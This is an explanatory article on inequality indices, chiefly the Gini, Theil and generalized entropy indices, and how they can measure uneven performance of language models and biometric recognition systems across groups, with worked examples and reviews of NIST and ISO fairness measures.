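# Inequality indices for measuring how unevenly AI models serve different groups

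## What an inequality index measures and which properties it can have

An inequality index is a function that maps a list of scores to one number, which is zero when all the scores are equal and grows as they move apart. Economists developed these indices, including the familiar Gini coefficient, to compare distributions of income. The functions aren't specific to money, and researchers have started to use them on machine-learning models, whose performance can vary considerably between groups of users.

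A developer might test two language models on the same questions in several languages and compute each model's accuracy in each language, meaning the fraction of questions it answers correctly. These accuracies are benefit scores, which represent how well a model serves a group or, in some evaluations, a single person. The developer can then use an inequality index to compare how unevenly the two models serve people.

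Two measures of inequality can rank the same models in opposite orders. In a hypothetical example with four language groups of equal size, Model A scores 0.60 for the first group and 0.90 for each of the other three, while Model B scores 0.70, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.95. Both average 0.825, but Model A has one very low score and Model B has two that are less low. Model A is more uneven by the gap between the best and worst scores, which is 0.30 for A and 0.25 for B. Model B is more uneven by the average distance of the scores from their mean, which is 0.1125 for A and 0.125 for B. Both calculations are correct, so someone who favours one model could choose the measure that makes it look more even.

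Economists had the same trouble with incomes, and they responded by debating which properties an index should have before debating formulas. They call these properties axioms. In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920), the British economist Hugh Dalton argued that economists should care about incomes for the sake of the welfare people get from them. He therefore rejected the view that they should measure the spread of incomes as a biologist measures the spread of a physical characteristic. Nobody knew exactly how income turns into welfare, so he could not derive a single correct index. He instead proposed general principles for testing any candidate index, citing Arthur Pigou's *Wealth and Welfare* (1912) for the first.

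Anthony Atkinson gave the approach its modern mathematical form in 1970. According to *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2017), Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas a year earlier, but Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his article. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues brought the axioms to algorithmic fairness in 2018, in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*.

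### Properties that nearly every index shares

Write I(x₁, …, xₙ) for the value that an index gives to the scores of n equal-sized groups.

Zero at equality means that I(c, …, c) = 0 for every positive c, and that I is positive for any unequal list. A model that scores 0.825 for all four groups gets zero, and so does a model that scores 0.30 for all four, because an inequality index does not measure how good the scores are.

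Anonymity means that reordering the scores leaves I unchanged, so I(0.60, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90) = I(0.90, 0.60, 0.90, 0.90). Model A gets the same value whether its worst-served group speaks Danish or Amharic. This is fine for measuring how far apart the scores are, but it prevents the index from showing whether the poorest groups always score lowest. The concentration index, which health economists use, drops anonymity for that reason.

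The population principle means that copying the whole list any number of times leaves I unchanged. Model A's four scores therefore get the same value as a list of eight with 0.60 twice and 0.90 six times. Dalton called this the "principle of proportionate additions to persons". *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, by the sociologists Schwartz and Winship, notes that Amartya Sen renamed it the symmetry axiom for populations in 1973. The principle makes it possible to compare a benchmark of three languages with one of four, because copying the first list four times and the second three times gives both twelve entries.

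Schwartz and Winship also report an objection to it. If one person has all the income in each of two five-person villages, each village is as unequal as a village of five can be. If the villages merge, two of the ten people hold half the income each, which is less than the maximum inequality for ten people, because one person could hold everything. Martin and Gray argued in 1971 that all cases of maximal inequality are equally unequal, so the merged village should count as less unequal than either original village. Schwartz and Winship reply that this premise is wrong, because one person holding everything among a thousand others is much more unequal than one person holding everything among four. Their reply seems right for models as well. A model that works for one language in a hundred serves languages more unequally than a model that works for one in four, even if both are extreme cases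 for their number of languages.

Most of the theory depends on the transfer principle, which requires I to fall when an amount δ moves from a better-served group j to a worse-served group i, where δ is positive and no more than half the difference between xⱼ and xᵢ. In Model A, moving 0.05 from a group at 0.90 to the group at 0.60 gives 0.65, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, and every index with this property gives the new list a lower value. The limit on δ keeps group j from dropping below group i, and at the limit the two are equal. Critics of the axiom point out that no engineer literally takes accuracy from one language and gives it to another, but formally the axiom only compares two lists with the same total.

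The gap between best and worst and the average distance from the mean, which gave opposite answers about A and B, both violate this principle. If 0.05 moves from one of Model B's groups at 0.95 to one at 0.70, the scores become 0.70, 0.75, 0.90, 0.95, but the gap between best and worst is still 0.25. The average distance from the mean fails for the scores 0.65, 0.75, 0.95, 0.95. Moving 0.05 from the group at 0.75 to the group at 0.65 produces Model B's scores, but the average distance is 0.125 both before and after.

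Dalton had noticed the second problem in measures of income inequality. Taxing people just below the average income to pay pensions to the poorest leaves the average distance from the mean unchanged, so he called it a bad measure. The standard deviation satisfies his principle, and so does the mean difference, from which the Gini coefficient is calculated. Both of the failed summaries satisfy a weaker version of the principle, under which a transfer must not raise the index but need not lower it. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) sets out both versions, and economists normally mean the strict one.

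### Properties that divide the indices

Scale invariance means that I(λx₁, …, λxₙ) = I(x₁, …, xₙ) for every positive λ. Halving Model A's scores to 0.30, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 leaves the index unchanged, because the worst-served group's score is still two thirds of each other group's score. Economists call an index with this property "relative".

Translation invariance means that I(x₁ + c, …, xₙ + c) = I(x₁, …, xₙ) for any c that keeps the scores in range. Adding 0.05 to each of Model A's scores gives 0.65, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and again leaves the value unchanged, because the gap is still 0.30. An index with this property is called absolute.

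No index that obeys the transfer principle can be both relative and absolute. Dividing Model A's scores by three gives 0.20, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, and adding 0.55 to each then gives 0.75, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85. An index with both invariances would give this list the same value as Model A's original scores. But three transfers of 0.05, one from each group at 0.90 to the group at 0.60, also produce this list, so the transfer principle requires a lower value.

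The choice between a relative and an absolute index does not by itself change how A and B compare, because their averages are equal. It matters when a developer compares a model with its successor, because the two kinds of index can move in opposite directions and the developer could truthfully report either result. Suppose the next version of Model A scores 0.66, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97. Every relative index falls, because the worst-served group now scores 68 per cent of what the others score, up from 67. Every absolute index rises, because the gap has grown from 0.30 to 0.31.

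Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, finds scale invariance attractive when the unit is arbitrary, as in a currency conversion. For accuracy, this means that an index should give the same result whether a score is written as 60 per cent or 0.60. Cowell is less sure of scale invariance when the general level changes, because a rearrangement of shares that counts as a reduction in inequality in a poor society might not count as one in a prosperous one. He still describes it as the standard assumption.

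Dalton accepted neither invariance. He defined inequality as the total welfare people would have under an equal distribution, divided by the total they actually have. On that definition, he argued, raising all incomes by the same proportion lowers inequality, and spending the same total on equal additions lowers it further. He proved the first claim only for two ways of turning income into welfare and left the general case open, so his case against scale invariance depends on his definition. None of the seven measures of spread he tested fell when all incomes rose by the same proportion. The relative measures stayed the same and the absolute ones rose, so he kept the relative ones as less objectionable.

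The other two contested properties concern groups inside larger groups. Suppose the four languages belong to two language families. An index has additive decomposability if its value is always the sum of a between-family part and a within-family part. The between-family part is the index's value when each language's score is replaced by its family's average. The within-family part is a weighted sum of the index's values within each family. For Model B, the two parts must add up to the same total however the languages are grouped. If its two weak languages form one family and its two strong languages the other, the family averages are 0.70 and 0.95, and all the inequality is between families. If each family has one weak and one strong language, both families average 0.825, and all the inequality is within families.

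Subgroup consistency is a weaker property. It requires the overall index to rise when the scores inside one family become more unequal, provided that the scores in the other families and the size and average of every family stay the same. For example, if the four scores of A and the four scores of B are two possible results for one family, and the same second family is added to each, an index that gives A a higher value than B must also give a higher value to the combined list that contains A. Few people would reject this requirement, but it greatly narrows the choice of index. Cowell explains that a scale-invariant index with this property for every possible division into groups must be a generalized entropy index or a simple rescaling of one. The generalized entropy class includes the two Theil indices.

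### The Lorenz curve and what the shared properties settle

In 1905 the American economist Max Lorenz proposed a way of drawing a distribution that turns out to fit these axioms exactly. The Lorenz curve orders people from worst-served to best-served and plots, for each percentage x, the share of the total benefit that the worst-served x per cent hold. If all scores are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal, since the bottom quarter, for example, holds a quarter of the total. Otherwise it sags below the diagonal.

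| Worst-served part of the population | Model A, cumulative score | Model B, cumulative score | Model A, share of total | Model B, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 18.2% | 21.2% |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.40 | 45.5% | 42.4% |
| 75% | 2.40 | 2.35 | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| 100% | 3.30 | 3.30 | 100% | 100% |

One list Lorenz-dominates another if its curve is never below the other's and is above it somewhere. The list 0.75, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, with cumulative scores of 0.75, 1.60, 2.45 and 3.30, dominates both models. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because their curves cross at 37.5 per cent of the population. B's curve is higher at the bottom quarter, and A's is higher at the half and at three quarters.

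Atkinson's 1970 theorem explains why the crossing matters. In the version that Gajdos and Weymark (2012) give in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, it concerns two distributions with the same mean and shows that three conditions are equivalent:

- The first distribution's Lorenz curve lies nowhere below the second's.
- A series of equalizing transfers leads from the second distribution to the first.
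- Total welfare is at least as high under the first as under the second, for every way of turning scores into welfare in which more is better and each further gain is worth no more than the last.

If one list's curve dominates the other's, meaning it lies above it, a series of transfers can turn the list with the lower curve into the list with the upper one. Each transfer lowers any index that obeys the transfer principle, so all such indices rank the two lists in the same order. An evaluator who has established dominance therefore doesn't need to worry about which of these indices to use.

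When the means differ, this guarantee extends only to relative indices, because a curve drawn in shares is scale-invariant. Cowell illustrates the relative case with United States household incomes between 1974 and 2004, when the average income of the bottom fifth grew by 10.1 per cent and that of the top fifth by 58.6 per cent. The 1974 curve lies above the 2004 curve throughout, and all seven indices that Cowell computed rose. Yet every fifth of the population had a higher average income in 2004. Economists capture this gain with the generalized Lorenz curve, which multiplies the shares by the mean, and on it 2004 lies above 1974. A new model release can likewise improve results for every language but most for the languages that were already ahead, and an inequality index would then reflect only the wider gap.

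When the curves cross, no series of equalizing transfers leads from either list to the other. For example, moving 0.10 from one of A's groups at 0.90 to the group at 0.60 gives 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.90. Reaching B then requires moving another 0.10 from the group at 0.80 to the two groups at 0.90, half to each. The first step lowers every index and the second raises every index. The shared axioms don't determine which step has the larger effect, so that depends on the index.

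The third condition in the theorem shows how that choice can change which model ranks higher. If accuracy above 0.70 is worth nothing extra to a user, each score counts only up to 0.70. Model A then totals 2.70 and Model B totals 2.80, so B ranks higher. If the benefit instead stops growing at 0.90, Model A totals 3.30 and Model B totals 3.20, so A ranks higher. Both caps fit Atkinson's conditions, and smooth curves close to them give the same two rankings. Evaluators can only choose between the caps by judging what accuracy is worth to the people who depend on it. Aaberge and colleagues describe it as Atkinson's fundamental insight that measuring inequality cannot be a purely objective statistical exercise, because every index reflects a view about distribution.

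Lorenz curves often cross, at least for incomes. Schwartz and Winship compared every pair of twelve countries using Simon Kuznets's data from around 1950, and the curves crossed at least once in 50 of the 66 pairs. The Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), both relative indices that obey the transfer principle, ranked only ten pairs in opposite orders, so they agreed on about forty of the pairs whose curves crossed. With two equal-sized groups, the curves have a single bend at the midpoint and cannot cross, so all relative indices that obey the transfer principle rank any two models in the same order. These indices can begin to disagree when there are three groups.

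A further assumption makes it possible to rank some distributions whose curves cross. *More on the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson, 2008; written in 1973) does this with third-order stochastic dominance, which in effect requires that a transfer across a given gap count for more when it happens lower on the scale. Every index that meets this requirement and the shared axioms gives Model A the higher value, because the one step from A to B that reduces inequality reaches the very bottom, while the two that increase it happen near the top. The Gini coefficient does not meet the requirement. Atkinson showed in 1970 that it is most sensitive to transfers in the middle of a typical income distribution.

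## The case for the Gini index

The Italian statistician Corrado Gini published his measure of inequality in 1912, and it's still the one most people have heard of. Its formula takes the average gap between two groups and divides it by twice the average score:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

Here μ is the mean score, and the sums run over all n² ordered pairs, including each group paired with itself.

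Model A scores 0.60, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90. Of its sixteen ordered pairs, six have a gap of 0.30 and ten have no gap, so the average gap is 0.1125. Dividing this by twice the mean score (2 × 0.825 = 1.65) gives a Gini of 0.068. Model B has the same mean but scores 0.70, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.95. Eight of its pairs have a gap of 0.25 and the rest have none, so the average gap is 0.125 and the Gini is 0.076, which makes B the more unequal model by this index.

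The Gini also equals twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal. The curves of A and B cross, with B's closer to the diagonal at the bottom of the population and A's closer over the upper part. The area between the two curves is larger in the upper part, so the Gini rates A as more equal.

Researchers already apply the formula to language models in this form. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) treats accuracy as the resource and computes its Gini index across 59 countries to measure how evenly models simulate the values of people in each. It also reports the gap and the ratio between the highest and lowest accuracy, and the coefficient of variation.

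### The weights behind the index

Multiplying the mean, μ, by (1 − G) gives a score for the whole model, 0.769 for A and 0.763 for B. This score is the average, over all ordered pairs, of the lower score in each pair. The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them. Over all pairs, the averages have a mean of μ and the half-gaps have a mean of μG, so the lower scores have a mean of μ(1 − G).

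Counting pairs shows how much each group contributes. The worst-served of four groups has the lower score in seven of the sixteen pairs: one with itself and six with the others. The next group has the lower score in five, the next in three, and the best-served group only in the pair with itself. For Model A this gives

(7 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.90) / 16 = 0.769.

With n groups, the weight on the i-th lowest score is (2(n − i) + 1)/n².

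A model that scored 0.769 for all four groups would get the same result. Economists call 0.769 the equally distributed equivalent, the uniform score that is as good as the actual unequal ones. On this reading, A's unevenness is as bad as a drop of 0.056 in its average accuracy. Unlike the index alone, the equivalent also reflects how good the scores are, so a model that scores 0.30 for everyone has an equivalent of only 0.30.

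The weights depend on a group's rank, not on the size of its shortfall. Model A's worst-served group would have a weight of 7/16 at either 0.30 or 0.60, and moving 0.05 to it from the next group up would add 0.00625 to the weighted average in both cases. The Gini therefore does not reflect the view that a model is useless at 0.30 and that gains there are more urgent. The effect of moving a given amount depends on how many groups lie between the giver and the receiver, which is why Atkinson found the index most sensitive near the middle of a typical income distribution, where most people are.

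The Gini index has no parameter to set, so an evaluator can't tune it to suit a preferred model. But its fixed weights are a judgement too. With four languages, the index gives accuracy for the worst-served language exactly seven times the weight of accuracy for the best-served, and nothing about serving four languages justifies that ratio.

### The audit of 126 face recognition algorithms

Outside economics, the most detailed argument for the Gini comes from biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by their faces, voices or fingerprints. A face recognition algorithm compares two photographs and declares a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Its false match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of different people that it declares a match. Its false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that it fails to match.

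By 2021 two research bodies had proposed ways to summarise how false match and false non-match rates vary between groups. The Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which finds the largest difference between any two groups in each rate and subtracts a weighted sum of the two differences from 1. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed the Inequity Rate, which divides the highest group's value by the lowest group's for each rate, raises each ratio to the power of its weight, and multiplies the results. Both measures give false matches a weight of α and false non-matches a weight of 1 − α.

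Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested the two measures on real error rates. They copied the rates by hand from a 2019 NIST report, which covered 126 algorithms and eight groups by race and sex. They wanted a measure to meet three criteria:

- Each type of error should have an intuitive influence on the result, at ordinary weights and realistic error rates.
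- The scale should have recognisable reference points, most simply a minimum and a maximum.
- Evaluators should be able to calculate the measure even when a group has no errors.

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate failed on intuitive influence because false matches are much rarer than false non-matches. For one algorithm, false non-match rates ran from 1.29 to 6.54 per cent across the groups, and false match rates from 0.001 to about 0.05 per cent. The worst group had about fifty times as many false matches as the best, but the difference in rates was only 0.0005, compared with 0.0525 for false non-matches. With equal weights the measure comes to about 0.97, and false matches account for less than 1 per cent of the distance from a perfect 1. More than 95 per cent of the values in the audit fell between 0.9 and 1. The median contribution of false matches passed one half only when α, the weight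 on false matches, reached 0.99.

Ratios avoid that problem, and the same algorithm has an Inequity Rate of about 16. But the Inequity Rate failed the other two criteria. It has no upper limit (the highest value in the audit was 63.1), and it is undefined when a group's error rate is zero.

Howard and colleagues then proposed a replacement, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability, or GARBE:

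GARBE = α G\*(false match rates) + (1 − α) G\*(false non-match rates), where G\* = G × n/(n − 1)

GARBE includes the factor n/(n − 1) to correct a downward bias in small samples. The factor also raises the maximum Gini for n groups from 1 − 1/n to 1. With equal weights, GARBE ranged from 0.165 to 0.618 across the 126 algorithms. The median Gini was 0.74 for false matches and 0.33 for false non-matches, so neither type of error dominated the result. GARBE can be calculated if at least one group has some errors of each type. It met all three criteria, but it measures inequality in errors, and measuring inequality in accuracy instead can produce a different ranking.

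The same team wrote the criteria and designed the measure that met them. More importantly, the criteria concern whether people can read and compute a number, and other indices would also meet them. For example, the coefficient of variation divided by √(n − 1) also runs from 0 to 1, puts both types of error on a common scale and works with zeros. The audit is good evidence for replacing the two earlier measures with a bounded relative index, but not for choosing the Gini over other such indices.

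Elobaid, Ramoly and colleagues (2024), in *Sum of Group Error Differences*, add in GARBE's favour that measures based on the best and worst groups ignore everyone in between, so a system that fails one group can get the same result as a system that fails several. If a second language in Model A fell from 0.90 to 0.60, the largest gap would still be 0.30, but the Gini would rise from 0.068 to 0.100. Elobaid and colleagues mainly object that GARBE has no global reference point, so it doesn't show how large the bias is. They also object that it uses only false matches between people of the same group, but this concerns the data more than the formula, and Howard and colleagues had noted the same gap in their own dataset.

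Howard and colleagues did not recommend choosing an algorithm by GARBE alone, because an algorithm that never declares a match treats every group identically. They plotted GARBE against the overall false non-match rate and kept only the algorithms that no other algorithm beat on both. This left nine of the 126. The most accurate of the nine, from DiDi, had a false non-match rate of 0.22 per cent and a GARBE of 0.54. One from Intellifusion had a higher false non-match rate, 0.38 per cent, but a lower GARBE, 0.37. The buyer still has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra inequality. Howard and colleagues also warned that merging groups can lower the Gini, and asked evaluators to report how they had defined the groups.

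### Rare errors and small numbers of groups

Chouchane, Busch and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics*, repeated the comparison on five voice recognition systems, using speakers of nine nationalities. At a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, they could calculate the Inequity Rate for only one system, because in each of the other four, at least one nationality had no false matches. They could calculate GARBE for all five, and its values ranged from 0.19 to 0.61 across the possible weights. They concluded that only GARBE met the three criteria.

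The Gini index may carry little information even when evaluators can calculate it. Each nationality contributed 2,208 comparisons between different speakers, so a false match rate of 0.1 per cent means about two false matches per nationality. If all nine nationalities had the same true rate, and the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce a corrected Gini of around 0.37. Chouchane and colleagues found a median of 0.55 for false matches, so some of the inequality is probably real, but much of it could be noise. The failure of the Inequity Rate was at least a sign that the data were thin.

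Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, encountered the same problem with general-purpose models. They showed pairs of faces to nine open models that accept images and text, and asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that the two were the same person. One model gave only two distinct answers, so they analysed the other eight. They computed three measures based on the worst group and, instead of GARBE, the Gini of the false match rates alone, without the n/(n − 1) correction.

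In the comparison of ethnic groups, the ratios became infinite at the strictest threshold for every model that could reach it, while the Gini ranged from 0.387 to 0.750. A Gini of 0.750 is the maximum for four groups and means that one group had all the false matches. But three of the four groups had only 670 to 800 comparisons each, so at a rate of 0.1 per cent, the expected number of false matches in each was less than one.

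The missing correction also affects one of their findings. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that the models are more even between men and women than between ethnic groups, partly because the largest Gini at a false match rate of 10 per cent was 0.123 for gender and 0.172 for ethnicity. But the plain Gini cannot exceed 0.5 with two groups or 0.75 with four. GARBE's correction raises the gender figure to 0.246 and the ethnicity figure to 0.229, which reverses the order.

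One argument against the correction is that it violates the population principle. Copying Model A's four scores to make eight leaves the plain Gini at 0.068, but lowers the corrected one from 0.091 to 0.078. However, the correction fits Martin and Gray's view that all cases of maximal inequality are equally unequal. If Schwartz and Winship are right to reject that view, the plain Gini is the better choice, and its lower maximum for two groups is not a defect. Either way, evaluators need to state which version they used.

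Öztürk and colleagues also found that a model can serve groups almost equally but badly. On a benchmark of four ethnic groups, the model with the lowest Gini, 0.020, had an error rate of 49 per cent, about as good as tossing a coin. The most accurate model had an error rate of 29 per cent and a Gini of 0.293.

### What the standards bodies adopted

Since the audit, evaluators have adopted GARBE's Gini index of each error rate, but the weighted sum of the two indices is less prominent.

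According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST reviewed the options in a 2022 draft report, added two criteria to Howard's three, and found no measure that suited its results perfectly. Its leading candidate was the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For false matches, this ratio ranged from just over 6 to more than 300. The Gini index compresses such extremes because it cannot exceed 1. If seven groups share one false match rate and an eighth has 50 times that rate, the corrected Gini is 0.86. At 300 times, it rises only to 0.97.

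The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was meanwhile drafting a standard for measuring how biometric systems perform across demographic groups. *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022) reports that by November 2022 the draft contained a measure of spread based on the Gini, and that the drafters had deprecated aggregate measures, which combine several differentials as GARBE does. The published standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024), gives two methods for comparing more than two groups: the worst rate relative to the geometric mean, and the Gini. Aggregate measures appear only in an informative annex. The standard prescribes no single fairness number, as Öztürk and colleagues note, and it leaves regulators and buyers to decide how much difference is acceptable. ISO now lists it as due for revision.

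NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, whose tables date from March 2025, also gives several summaries for each algorithm. For false matches and false non-matches separately, it reports the worst rate relative to the best, to the arithmetic mean and to the geometric mean, along with the average spread on a logarithmic scale and the Gini index. The page describes the Gini as the mean absolute difference divided by the mean, without the usual factor of two, so readers should check the formula before comparing its values with those from other sources.

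The index is now also used for scores other than errors. *Fairness measures for biometric quality assessment* (2024) applies the corrected Gini to the groups' mean or median image quality, because no standard measure existed.

### Groups inside larger groups

The Gini's main theoretical weakness is that it is not additively decomposable. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, an economics textbook, explains that the Gini is usually the sum of a within-group term, a between-group term and an overlap term, which is zero only when the groups' score ranges do not overlap.

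One of the textbook's exercises divides the incomes 3, 6, 9, 12, 24 and 36 in two ways. The usual method weights each group's Gini by its share of the people times its share of the income, and gives these results:

| Division | Within groups | Between groups | Overlap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 9 and 12, 24, 36 | 0.111 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.411 |
| 3, 24, 36 and 6, 9, 12 | 0.144 | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.411 |

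In the second division, 16 per cent of the inequality falls in neither the between-group part nor the within-group part. *Inequality Decomposition Analysis and the Gini Coefficient Revisited* (1993) locates this remainder as an area in the Lorenz diagram but doesn't assign it to either part. Applied researchers often read the between-group part as the inequality due to differences in group averages, and the within-group part as what would remain without those differences. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (2026) cautions that the Gini's parts need not have such clear interpretations. For language models, this problem would arise often, since most language families are likely to contain both well-served and badly served languages.

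*Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient* (Heikkuri and Schief, 2026) weakens the criticism by deriving a split into within-group and between-group terms that always add up to the total. It is the only split that satisfies the paper's axioms.

However, the Gini lacks subgroup consistency, as the textbook also notes, and no method of splitting the total can fix this. Suppose one language family has four languages, with scores from either Model A or Model B, and a second family has two languages that both score 0.70. Within the first family, the Gini is 0.068 with A's scores and 0.076 with B's. Across all six languages, it is 0.082 with A's scores and 0.071 with B's. Going from A to B therefore makes the first family more unequal but the whole list less unequal, even though both families keep their averages and the second family's scores don't change.

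The rank weights explain the reversal. Within its own family, A's worst language has a weight of 7, and the other three have 5, 3 and 1. In the full list, the two languages at 0.70 rank between them, so the worst language has a weight of 11 while the other three keep theirs. Raising the worst language from 0.60 to 0.70 therefore counts for more relative to changes in the other three. If the total is split into a within-family term and a between-family term, at least one must fall when B's scores replace A's. Either the within-family term falls although the only unequal family has become more unequal, or the between-family term falls although the family averages are the same.

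A defender of the Gini could accept this on the view that a language has a stronger claim to improvement when more languages are ahead of it. Adding two languages at 0.70 should then strengthen the claim of the one at 0.60. This view of fairness is coherent, but it makes the index awkward to use for managing a model, because a team responsible for one language family could lower the Gini of its own languages without changing their average and still raise the Gini of the whole model.

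## The case for Theil and generalized entropy indices

The generalized entropy indices have both of the group properties that the Gini lacks, additive decomposability and subgroup consistency. Each value of a parameter α (unrelated to the weight α in GARBE) gives a different index:

GE(α) = 1/(α(α − 1)) × (1/n) Σᵢ [(xᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

The formula divides by zero at α = 0 and α = 1, so economists use its limits at those values. The limit at 0 is the mean log deviation, (1/n) Σᵢ ln(μ/xᵢ). The limit at 1 is the Theil index, (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ) ln(xᵢ/μ). The economist Henri Theil took both from information theory. At α = 2 the index is half the squared coefficient of variation.

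In Model A, one language scores 0.727 times the mean and three score 1.091 times the mean. The Theil index is therefore (0.727 ln 0.727 + 3 × 1.091 ln 1.091)/4 = 0.0133. The same calculation gives 0.0115 for Model B, so A is more unequal by the Theil index, whereas B is more unequal by the Gini.

| α | Index | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mean log deviation | 0.0144 | 0.0116 |
| 1 | Theil | 0.0133 | 0.0115 |
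| 2 | Half the squared coefficient of variation | 0.0124 | 0.0115 |
| 4 | (no common name) | 0.0110 | 0.0115 |

The parameter α controls where on the scale a transfer affects the index most. Suppose a small amount of accuracy moves from a language at 0.90 to one at 0.60. Under the Theil index, the effect depends on the ratio of the two scores, so a transfer of the same size from 0.60 to 0.40 in the same list has the same effect. At α = 2, the effect depends on the difference between the scores, so a transfer from 0.60 to 0.30 has the same effect. Under the mean log deviation, the transfer from 0.60 to 0.30 has three times the effect of the one from 0.90 to 0.60.

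Lower values of α therefore give more weight to the worst-served groups. When α is above 2, a transfer across a given gap changes the index more near the top of the scale than near the bottom, which is hard to defend in a measure of fairness. The ranking of A and B reverses only in this range, at about α = 3.2.

These indices are harder to interpret than the Gini. When one language has all the accuracy, the Theil index equals ln n, which is 1.39 for four languages and 4.61 for a hundred. This fits Schwartz and Winship's view that the hundred-language case is more unequal, but it also means the index has no fixed maximum. The mean log deviation has no maximum even for a given number of languages, and becomes infinite if any language scores zero.

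### Why economists chose this family

The main argument for generalized entropy is a theorem from Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023), in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, set out its conditions as seven axioms:

- The index is continuous and anonymous.
- It is zero when all scores are equal and positive otherwise.
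- Its second derivatives are continuous.
- It is additively decomposable for every division into groups, with weights that depend only on the groups' sizes and means.
- It obeys the population principle.
- It obeys the transfer principle.
- It is scale-invariant.

Any index that meets all of these conditions is a generalized entropy index, apart from a constant positive multiplier.

Fine (2019), in *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability*, retraces the proof. An evaluator can group the same people in many ways, and every grouping has to give the same total. Together with anonymity and a value of zero at equality, this requirement forces the index to be a sum of terms f(xᵢ) − f(μ), divided by a quantity that depends only on the mean and the number of people. The function f must be strictly convex, so the index satisfies the transfer principle. Scale invariance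 then leaves only three possibilities for f: a power of x, which gives the general formula; −ln x, which gives the mean log deviation; and x ln x, which gives the Theil index. Linear terms can be added to f, but they cancel in the sum.

Speicher and colleagues cited this theorem when they brought the indices to machine learning, but they left out its most important condition, additive decomposability. They described generalized entropy as the only differentiable family with the population principle and scale invariance. The average of the Theil index and the mean log deviation is also differentiable and has both properties, but it is not in the family because it is not additively decomposable. The theorem therefore gives evaluators no reason to choose generalized entropy unless they want to split inequality by group.

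In *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, Shorrocks (1984) weakened that condition, requiring only that total inequality can be computed from each group's size, mean and inequality. Every index that meets the weaker condition is still an increasing function of an additively decomposable one. For example, the coefficient of variation always ranks models in the same order as GE(2), although it isn't additively decomposable itself.

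The theorem is more sensitive to which average represents a group. In *A general class of additively decomposable inequality measures*, Foster and Shneyerov (1999) replaced the arithmetic mean with a generalized mean and obtained a two-parameter class that includes the variance of logarithms. The arithmetic mean seems the right choice for accuracy because, if every language has the same number of test questions, a language family's average accuracy is the fraction of its questions that the model answers correctly.

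### How the total splits

For groups with sizes n_g and means μ_g, the decomposition is

GE(α) = Σ_g (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)^α GE_g(α) + between-group part

where GE_g is the index inside group g, and the between-group part is the index after every score has been replaced by its group's mean.

Suppose Model A's languages form two families, one scoring 0.60 and 0.90 and the other 0.90 and 0.90. The family averages are 0.75 and 0.90, and the Theil index of these averages is 0.0041. The index within the first family is 0.0201, which contributes 0.0092 when weighted by that family's 45.5 per cent share of the total score. The second family contributes nothing because its scores are equal. The between-family and within-family parts add up to 0.0133, the Theil index for all four languages, with no overlap term.

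*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* points out that subgroup consistency follows from the same formula. If the family averages don't change, neither does the between-group part, so any rise in inequality within a family must raise the total. Adding a second family of two languages, both at 0.70, to the original four gives a Theil index of 0.0122 with A's scores and 0.0110 with B's. A is still more unequal than B, as it was with four languages, whereas adding the second family reversed their order under the Gini.

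Bourguignon (1979) observed in *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures* that decomposable measures differ only in the weights they give to inequality within groups. Evaluators can't choose these weights independently of the index. According to *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, only the mean log deviation works with population shares as weights, and only the Theil index works with shares of total income (here, total benefit).

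Using the wrong weights can make the between-group part of an index negative, or zero when the group averages differ. Suppose three languages score 0, 0.80 and 0.80, with the first two in one family and the third in another. The Theil index is 0.405 overall and 0.693 inside the first family. If an evaluator weights that family by its two thirds of the languages, the within-group part is 0.462, which leaves a between-group part of −0.057. The correct weight for the Theil index is the family's share of the total score, one half, which gives 0.347 within groups and 0.059 between them. With population weights, the Gini's between-group part is exactly zero, although the family averages are 0.40 and 0.80.

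The mean log deviation's weights also make its within-group part easier to interpret. Only the mean log deviation's within-group part always equals the inequality that would remain if the differences between group averages were removed. If the developers of Model A scaled the scores in each family until both families averaged 0.825, the mean log deviation would fall to 0.0102, the same as its within-group part before the scaling. The Theil index would fall to 0.0101, but its within-group part before the scaling was 0.0092.

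At higher values of α, inequality within a well-served group counts more than the same inequality within a badly served group of equal size. An evaluator who is mainly worried about the badly served group has reason to object.

### From incomes to algorithms

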